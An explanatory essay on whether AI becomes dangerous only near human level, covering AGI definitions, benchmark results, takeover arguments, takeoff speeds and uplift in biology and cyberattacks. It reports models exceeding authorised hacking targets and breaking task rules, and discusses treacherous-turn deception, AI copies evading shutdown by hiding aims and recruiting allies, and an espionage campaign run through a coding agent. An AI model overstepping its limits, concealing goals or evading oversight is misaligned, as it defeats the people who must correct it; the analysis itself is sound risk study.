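# Does danger from AI begin only near human level, or earlier? How developers decide when a system is safe to connect or release

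## What "human level" means, and why it is hard to place a system below or above it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems outperform people at some tasks and fall well short of them at others. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much of that shortfall has to disappear before a system could do harm on a very large scale. Developers deciding when to add safeguards, connect a system to the internet or release it therefore have to judge whether it could cause a catastrophe while still being worse than people at most things.

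A catastrophe is harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, such as a large cyberattack or an engineered pathogen might cause. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The two may require different abilities. A system that could help someone black out a country might be far from able to take permanent control from humanity.

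How much harm a system does also depends on more than its skill. A system's capability is what it is able to do. OpenAI began to roll out its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that without its production safeguards, the model could use previously unknown software flaws to run arbitrary code inside hardened web browsers. This is a dangerous capability, meaning a specific skill that could enable severe harm whether or not the model is good at other work.

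Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has the chance. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible hacking tasks and counted how often they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while its successor, Astra, never did. OpenAI was testing its own models, and an outside test of many models was less reassuring. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

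Access is the set of tools, networks, data, money and permissions that a system can reach. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Astra has the same skills in a sandbox as on an office computer where it updates customer records and summarises email, but on the office computer its mistakes can change real records.

### Definitions that give different verdicts

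Human-level AI is, roughly, a system that can do most mentally demanding work about as well as a skilled person. Most of the literature calls it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions differ on how many tasks the system must be able to do and how well.

In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a scale that grades a system's performance separately from its breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the levels. An "Emerging" system is about equal to an unskilled person. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Narrow systems have their own grades, so AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a "Virtuoso" narrow system. The general chatbots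 of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI".

Morris and colleagues do not require a system to be deployed before it can be rated on their scale, because legal or safety concerns could keep a capable system off the market, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains. A system could therefore reach human level inside a company before the public used it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scale treats systems as either narrow or general, and propose five levels of generality instead.

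*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, defining AGI as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. It adapts the tests that psychologists use on people to score ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things from experience. A model that scores zero there cannot score above 90% overall, however good it is at everything else.

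The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, gave its panel a much more demanding definition. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected it in 2050 if so. People who think danger begins at human level will therefore get very different dates depending on which definition of human level they use.

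Definitions of human level disagree about GPT-5. "Levels of AGI" would place it at "Emerging AGI" or higher, since weaker models were already rated there. It falls 43 points short on the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a well-educated adult as the standard, and it would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's definition if it were weak in just one occupation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, attributes the failure on the well-educated-adult standard to the requirement that a system match humans across the whole profile of abilities. Google's researchers have also moved toward profiles. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on "Levels of AGI", offers a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that a general system should match.

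### Uneven ability

A system has uneven ability when it is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so no single level describes it. Astra's results from September to November 2026 are a good example.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | 100% | OpenAI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | OpenAI |
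| AutomationBench | Automate multi-step office workflows | 41.4% | OpenAI |
| GDPx | Finish realistic professional tasks within eight hours, in 11 fields | 9.6% | Tamindir |
| GDPx, law only | The same, for legal work | 0% | Tamindir |

Benchmark designers choose how hard to make their tasks, so these percentages do not share a scale, and Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench does not mean it is 41.4% as good as an office worker. Safety filters also lowered Astra's GDPx score. Without the cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks, where those filters intervened, Astra ranks first among the models. However, no model completed any legal task, and the best overall score, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 12%.

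ARC-AGI-3 allows a more direct comparison with people. It is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports results for Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. With the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. The human data came from about 500 members of the public.

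OpenAI's launch table sets the 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. That comparison is fair for ranking companies' models, but the 99.9% matters more for judging danger, because a customer or an attacker will use the setup that works best. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out the most a model can do, and a tester who does it poorly may place a system below people on a task where it is above them. OpenAI had found that poor elicitation had understated Sol's ability. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that a model which had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics,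 did so badly at these games.

A claim that AI is below human level at some task may also be out of date within months, because gaps can close quickly. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two of the leading models at the time.

### Measuring ability in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a large suite of varied tasks on one scale, the time people take to do them. A model then attempts the same tasks and usually fails more often on the longer ones. METR fits a curve to the results in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an even chance of success. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model takes.

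A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. On the curve these figures imply, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Extrapolating to 90% reliability gives a horizon of roughly seven minutes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, the limit of what the suite could then measure.

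A model can be too unreliable to keep a company's books and still be reliable enough to help someone break into them, because how much reliability a person needs depends on what they are doing. An attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed needs only one success. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, by OpenAI's count. A firm that leaves a model alone with its accounts needs every attempt to succeed, so a test that counts only repeated success is a better guide. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

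METR updated its measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had already struggled to get a firm measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The new suite includes much longer tasks, and on it Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week. The length of the tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are secondhand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes them from The Information.

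In the same update, the models did poorly on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Training may be part of the reason. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) describes poor judgment at an AI-run shop in San Francisco, which fell behind on its rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

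OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company's agents (models that carry out multi-step work with tools) can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that time horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's benchmark implies, and that the gap is growing. He attributes this to evaluators favouring tasks with a clear pass or fail, when real work is messier. His argument is a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-week horizon can work unsupervised for a week. It is less reassuring about danger, because breaking into a computer also has a clear pass or fail.

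### The argument over whether Astra counts

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted by Siegler. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. The company's launch materials make no formal claim that it does, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The company's Charter, quoted in the same article, defines AGI as systems that work with a high degree of autonomy and outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra's results on office and professional tasks are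 weak evidence that it meets this definition.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It describes Astra as meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, also thinks Astra falls short of conventional definitions of AGI and that high benchmark scores do not establish general ability.

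The consultancy Forrester disagrees. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* applies criteria Forrester published in August 2025 (learning new skills, collaborating and building tools) and finds that Astra meets the lowest of four stages. Forrester also accuses Marcus of changing his standard, since he helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then turned to a list of harder requirements. The complaint has some merit, but Forrester concedes that what Astra learns "dies with the run". That looks very much like the gap in long-term memory that lowered GPT-5's score by a tenth under the definition Marcus helped write.

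The disagreement over "human level" is largely about which abilities should count. Astra's skill at attacking browsers is the same under every definition, so choosing a definition does not settle when danger begins. Some people think a catastrophe requires a system near or above human level, one that can plan and adapt across many kinds of work and perhaps set off an intelligence explosion by improving its own successors. Others think a single dangerous capability is enough. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are mediocre at nearly everything else. Marcus argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) that danger depends mostly on what people connect a system to and trust it with, so even a mediocre model could do great damage with enough access.

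## The view that catastrophe requires a system near or above human level

People who hold this view are mostly worried about existential catastrophe, and especially about losing control of AI for good. Their argument has three premises:

1. To take control permanently, an AI system would have to defeat the people trying to stop it.
2. Defeating them would take broad strategic ability, which includes planning, persuasion, hacking, research and the management of money and allies.
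3. People would notice a weaker system doing harm, and would correct it or switch it off before the damage became permanent.

If all three are true, the decisive danger begins when a system comes close to human level, at least in the abilities that win conflicts.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts power-seeking AI with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread and cannot outthink the people containing it. Similarly, an AI that does not seek power could do a lot of harm with the power it already has, but it would not resist attempts to stop it. Carlsmith finds it hard to see why people would fail to contain such a problem before it became existential.

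The argument is much weaker for a catastrophe that kills thousands of people and then ends, because whoever causes it only has to act before anyone responds, rather than overcome resistance for years. One can therefore consistently accept all three premises and still expect terrible harm from weaker systems.

### Superintelligence and the first critical try

The oldest version of the view puts the danger well above human level. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good, a mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He was hopeful about it and opened his paper by claiming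 that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though he added that it would have to be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). His "crossover" is the point after which most of a system's improvement comes from its own work rather than its developers'. Progress after that point might be fast enough to give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world.

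Bostrom also explained why developers might learn very little from a system's good behaviour. A system with hostile goals that was too weak to win would do best to behave well, because misbehaviour would get it corrected or shut down. It would turn on people only when it expected to succeed, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. Suppose that a trustworthy system and a deceptive one would each pass a safety test 99% of the time. A pass would not change the odds that a system is trustworthy. Testers would learn something only if the deceptive system failed more often than the trustworthy one.

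In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot rely on the usual engineering practice of learning from failures when a failure would kill everyone. They have to get a system's goals right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Weaker systems are "passively safe" because they would not kill everyone even if their goals were wrong. Developers can experiment on them freely, but what they learn has to carry over to a system with options that the weaker ones never had.

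Yudkowsky expects many problems in alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals that are safe for people, to appear only late. One example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If this deception appears about as early as a typical problem, then around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear only after it does. He admits that this estimate is a guess made in ignorance. He also sees no reason for progress to pause at human level. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself.

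In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the same difficulty in terms of "before" and "after". Developers have to test their methods before a system can overpower humanity, and the methods have to work after it can. The problem is worse when there is a large gap in capability between the tested systems and the dangerous one, because experience with a far weaker system would be much less useful than experience with one almost as capable.

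### Why human level might be enough

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines a system that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so once training ends, the developer can use the same hardware to run many copies.

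Karnofsky takes his numbers from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computation needed for human-level AI. He assumes 10^30 operations to train the system and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The training hardware could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

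The result depends only on the ratio between the two amounts of computation. If each copy took ten times as much computation to run, there would still be 30 million. Models that spend more computation on each problem would reduce the number further, but it would have to fall very far to match the size of a large company's staff.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, gives another reason to doubt that a system would stay at human level for long. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he points out that copies can pool what each has learned, and that computers take in text far faster than people can. He concludes that a computer with a human's ability to learn would generally surpass human intelligence. A developer's copies may therefore be far above human level collectively, even if each one is roughly at human level.

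Cold Takes argues that switching off the servers might not stop the copies, because they could recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or appear to work for their owners while using the owners' machines for something else. They would wait for a good opportunity and avoid isolated attacks that were bound to fail. Having many companies and governments with their own AI would not help if all the systems cooperated with one another.

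These replies describe what might happen if the copies shared a goal hostile to people. Karnofsky assumes such a goal in that essay and leaves the question of why they would have it for later. Agents did coordinate in one of the 2026 break-ins, so the assumption is less strange than it was, but keeping a plan secret across hundreds of millions of copies is much harder. The arithmetic does show that a system can have enormous total capacity without being smarter than a person.

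### Dangerous without matching people at everything

Carlsmith's version of the argument requires less than human level in some respects and more in others. He considers systems that meet three conditions. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best people at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model accurately represents the effects of gaining or losing power over people.

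AlphaGo meets the planning condition but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go. Writing an excellent business plan on request is not enough for a chatbot to meet the planning condition, since it may not have written the plan to further any objective of its own. Carlsmith's test for strategic awareness is whether the system could predict, about as accurately as a person, what would happen if it resisted being shut down. Many current chatbots could make a sensible prediction, but he also requires the system to use that knowledge when it plans.

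A system could meet all three conditions without matching people at everything. It could, for example, be very bad at running a shop. Carlsmith otherwise gives the view much of its support, but he says that he deliberately included weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening. He also concedes that he has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that there is one.

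It is hard to tell whether GPT-6 Astra meets his first condition. Hacking is on his list of tasks, and Astra turned every known flaw in one benchmark into a working attack. But he also requires that a system be able to automate such tasks more or less completely, and a test with a clear pass or fail cannot establish that.

Carlsmith's conditions describe a system that could threaten humanity, but he does not think every such system would. In 2021 he estimated about a 65% chance that developers could build one at a feasible cost by 2070. He put the chance of existential catastrophe by then at about 5%, because several other things would also have to go wrong, including developers deploying systems with bad objectives and people failing to correct them. He later raised the catastrophe estimate to more than 10%.

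### Would people notice in time?

The premise that control requires broad ability seems right for a system acting alone. People often support it by pointing out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, a more intelligent species. Carlsmith calls this comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. A single uneducated human might also do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power comes partly from large groups and accumulated technology, which an AI could use by working through people and companies.

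The weakest premise is that people will catch less capable systems in time, which requires that the harm be visible and that someone act on it. A system that can conceal its goals may arrive well before one that can defeat humanity, and developers would then see only good behaviour while they could still correct it. If systems make clumsy attempts at concealment first, developers will get a warning. Which happens first is an empirical question. The treacherous turn is an argument about what a sufficiently clever system would do, so it cannot establish the level of capability at which concealment starts.

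People may also see a warning and carry on. In the scenario Cold Takes describes, AI systems cause scattered trouble, but the world keeps using them because they are so useful. Carlsmith's point that harm is limited by the power a system already has is reassuring only while that power is small, and a company that has given its systems control of a power grid has lost some of that protection.

Some sceptics accept that only a vastly superhuman system could be catastrophic and conclude that there is little to worry about now. Krakovna's *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015) described others who dismissed AI risk because an intelligence explosion sounded like science fiction. She thought an explosion fairly likely, but argued that general AI would pose an existential risk even if one were impossible. With internet access, a general system could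 copy itself onto thousands of hacked computers, and people already struggle to remove ordinary viruses. Researchers would be tempted not to isolate the system because isolation would be inconvenient. Governments and universities might respond too slowly even if the system took years to surpass people.

The sceptics' conclusion also needs up-to-date evidence. In the months after ChatGPT's release, Bengio wrote that AI systems people could lose control of did not yet exist. Anyone who makes that claim in late 2026 has to show that current systems are still well short of the level that matters, which is very hard because their abilities are uneven.

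### Gradual or sudden

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that weaker AI would transform the world before anyone built a superintelligent system. He reasoned that a worse version of AGI would be easier to build than the finished version and would have almost as large an impact. He expected the world economy to double over a four-year period, growing by about 19% a year, before it first doubled in a single year. People call this a "slow takeoff", although AI's large effects would come sooner than in a fast takeoff.

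On this view, AI systems that can do serious damage exist for some time before any system can take over, which gives developers and governments a chance to gain experience with dangerous systems. Christiano warned that this period might last only a few years, with everything changing quickly, so people could still fail to use it. The view also undermines the idea that nothing very bad can happen until AI reaches human level.

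Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the comparison with chimpanzees. Their brains are only about three times smaller than ours, yet their technology is incomparably worse, so a modest increase in brainpower seems to have produced an enormous jump in technological ability. He replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas companies try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can, so an AI slightly below the critical level would be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

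Gradual progress can still be too fast to manage. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The essay discusses a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

The evidence so far is mixed. METR's time horizons have grown very quickly but fairly steadily, which fits Christiano's view. The leap in ARC-AGI-3 scores within a few months looks more sudden. But a benchmark score can jump even when the underlying ability grows smoothly, because a model slightly too weak for every puzzle scores zero.

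Christiano and Yudkowsky found one question on which to test their views. In late 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano at first gave less than 4%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. These results count somewhat in Yudkowsky's favour, though Christiano had said that AI could reach this standard well before it had a massive economic effect.

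People who expect a sudden transition often compare it to a nuclear reactor. If each fission causes k further fissions on average, and k is below 1, a single fission leads to 1 ÷ (1 − k) fissions in total, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k passes 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. A small, smooth change in k therefore produces an abrupt change in the reaction. Progress in AI that improves AI might change just as abruptly once each improvement led to more than one further improvement of the same size. MIRI also argues that an AI powerful enough to matter would be like a reactor core, which stays safe only while its operators actively maintain the properties that prevent a meltdown.

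The comparison has limits. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole process of developing AI, including training, evaluation and deployment, and adds two factors that the simple sum leaves out. The first is that improvements become harder to find as capability advances, which could bring the equivalent of k back below 1. The second is a delay before a more capable model makes researchers more productive. If that delay lasts months, even a process that had passed the critical point might look like ordinary growth for a while, which would give developers more time to act but make it harder for them to tell that they should. Delay also matters in real reactors, which are controllable largely because a small share of their neutrons arrive late.

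### How far AI already speeds up AI research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure how close AI development is to such a point. They use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They are more interested in self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more outside inputs such as human researchers or training hardware. On their analysis, Good was wrong to say that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because even if a machine can do all the research, new ideas may get harder to discover or something else may be in short supply.

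Their basic model concerns algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Progress accelerates by itself if

s + (r × c) > 1

Here s is the percentage by which a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of new improvements, leaving aside any help from better AI. It is low if the easy ideas have already been found. A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency also makes AI models c% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability raises the rate of new improvements by r%, so this loop contributes c × r. If s were 0.4, for example, c × r would have to be more than 0.6 for the total to exceed 1. Economists have found that s alone is well below 1 in older industries, from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress there has required more and more research effort.

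Cunningham and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been roughly 9% since coding agents appeared, but they stress that both their data and their model are very uncertain. They also find ample evidence that the figure is rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

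Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. This is consistent with the 26% figure, because even if Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. That estimate is rough, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, but it explains how AI's share of the work can grow much faster than the pace of research.

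Computing power for experiments is one likely bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A thousand automated researchers would not help much if they were all waiting for the same chips. Sales of better AI can pay for more chips, which creates another, slower feedback loop.

AI may also speed up only some parts of AI development. Suppose two steps in training each use half the computing power, and AI research eliminates the computing needed for one of them. Training then needs half as much computing power, and further progress has to come from the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which development accelerates for a while and then slows.

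Their model also allows for an acceleration that is narrow in another sense. AI improves fastest at tasks where a program can check the answer, including much of the work of making algorithms more efficient. Each gain in efficiency might speed up the next for some time without making systems much better at persuasion, strategy or judgment, the broad abilities that the argument about human level depends on. The same progress would probably improve coding, and with it the ability to find and exploit software flaws.

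## The view that one dangerous skill is enough

A harmful project usually has several steps, and it fails if any one of them fails. Someone planning a large cyberattack might be able to choose a target and pay for servers but be unable to break in. An AI system that could break in might make the attack succeed, even if it were bad at choosing targets or managing money, because a person would do those parts. On this view, danger begins when a system can do the hardest remaining step, however poor it is at everything else.

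A Transformer article argues that an expert with bad intentions would need only a model with strong biological abilities to develop a new weapon. It compares a narrow but dangerous model to a toddler with a gun. The article concedes that losing control of AI depends on AGI. Helping with a weapon requires less capability, because the user can supply the goal, the planning and the patience.

### The arithmetic of the hardest step

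Suppose a group has a 0.9 chance of managing the first step of a project, a 0.9 chance of managing the second and a 0.05 chance of managing the third. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole project succeeds is the product:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0405

An AI system then raises the chance of the third step to 0.5 and does nothing for the other two:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405

The project is now ten times as likely to succeed. These numbers are invented, but they make it easy to compare different kinds of help.

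| Situation | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.05% |
| AI makes an easy step certain | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.5% |
| AI helps with the hard step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 40.5% |
| Two hard steps, no AI | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.225% |
| Two hard steps, AI helps with one | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.25% |

Even perfect help with an easy step barely changes the result, so a system's average ability across the three steps is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. People who hold this view are therefore not reassured when a model does badly at office work.

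The last two rows show a weakness in the argument. One dangerous skill is enough only if the attacker can manage the other steps. When two steps are hard, help with one still multiplies the chance of success by ten, but the project will almost certainly fail anyway.

A small chance per group also matters more when many groups try. If ten groups in the first situation tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 34%. With AI help on the hard step, it would rise to over 99%. Real steps are not fully independent, since a group good at one is often good at the others, and a failed attempt may alert the police or teach the group something. The arithmetic is best used to find which step matters, not to forecast.

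This help is usually called "uplift", meaning how much more a person can achieve with the AI than with the other tools available. In the example, the uplift on the third step is tenfold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model helps much more than other resources with the steps that usually stop people, such as obtaining materials or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, cautions that information alone may not be enough for someone who has no laboratory or materials. Such a person faces more than one hard step, as in the fourth row of the table.

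### Chemistry and biology

An early example came from drug discovery. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described how they had reversed the scoring of a model that designs medicines, so that it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design, recounts that the model generated tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, and the software predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic.

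This model only proposed molecules, so it was about as far from human level as a useful AI system can be. The researchers published the result as a warning and withheld the operational details. They never made any of the molecules, so nobody knows whether the predictions were right. The review concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a helpful system, and that this hazard does not depend on how toxic those molecules were.

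Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, replied that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. The reply uses the weakest-step argument well against a popular example. Anyone content with a known poison doesn't need to design one, so a better way of designing poisons would hardly help them. Making and spreading the poison would be as hard as before.

Chatbots might help with more of the steps, because they can explain procedures and suggest what went wrong. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.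 One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Neither group received a protocol or a list of materials to use.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. But the difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance when Hong and colleagues counted everyone who had enrolled.

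Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model that pooled the evidence from all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and even a lower chance of success. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. For the three core tasks together, the model estimated an effect of 1.32, again with a wide range. This combined effect can't be found by multiplying 1.42 by itself, because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks.

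The internet group's success rate was close to the 0.05 in the invented example. If AI had raised it to 0.5, about 38 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four, and the difference would have been obvious. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not remove the hardest step for novices, but weak evidence about smaller effects. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. With the success rates they actually saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Detecting a 1.4-fold increase from such a low starting point would take well over a thousand people in each group.

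Newer models may do better. Participants in the trial easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing genetic sequences. Those errors came from weaknesses in the models' knowledge and reasoning, which have improved a great deal since. Other difficulties may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

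The trial's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain anything, which made their work easier than a real attempt. But they were limited to four hours a day, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help, which made it harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

### Cyberattacks

Every step of a cyberattack can take place on a computer, so an AI needs no manual skill to carry one out. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into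 a handful of them.

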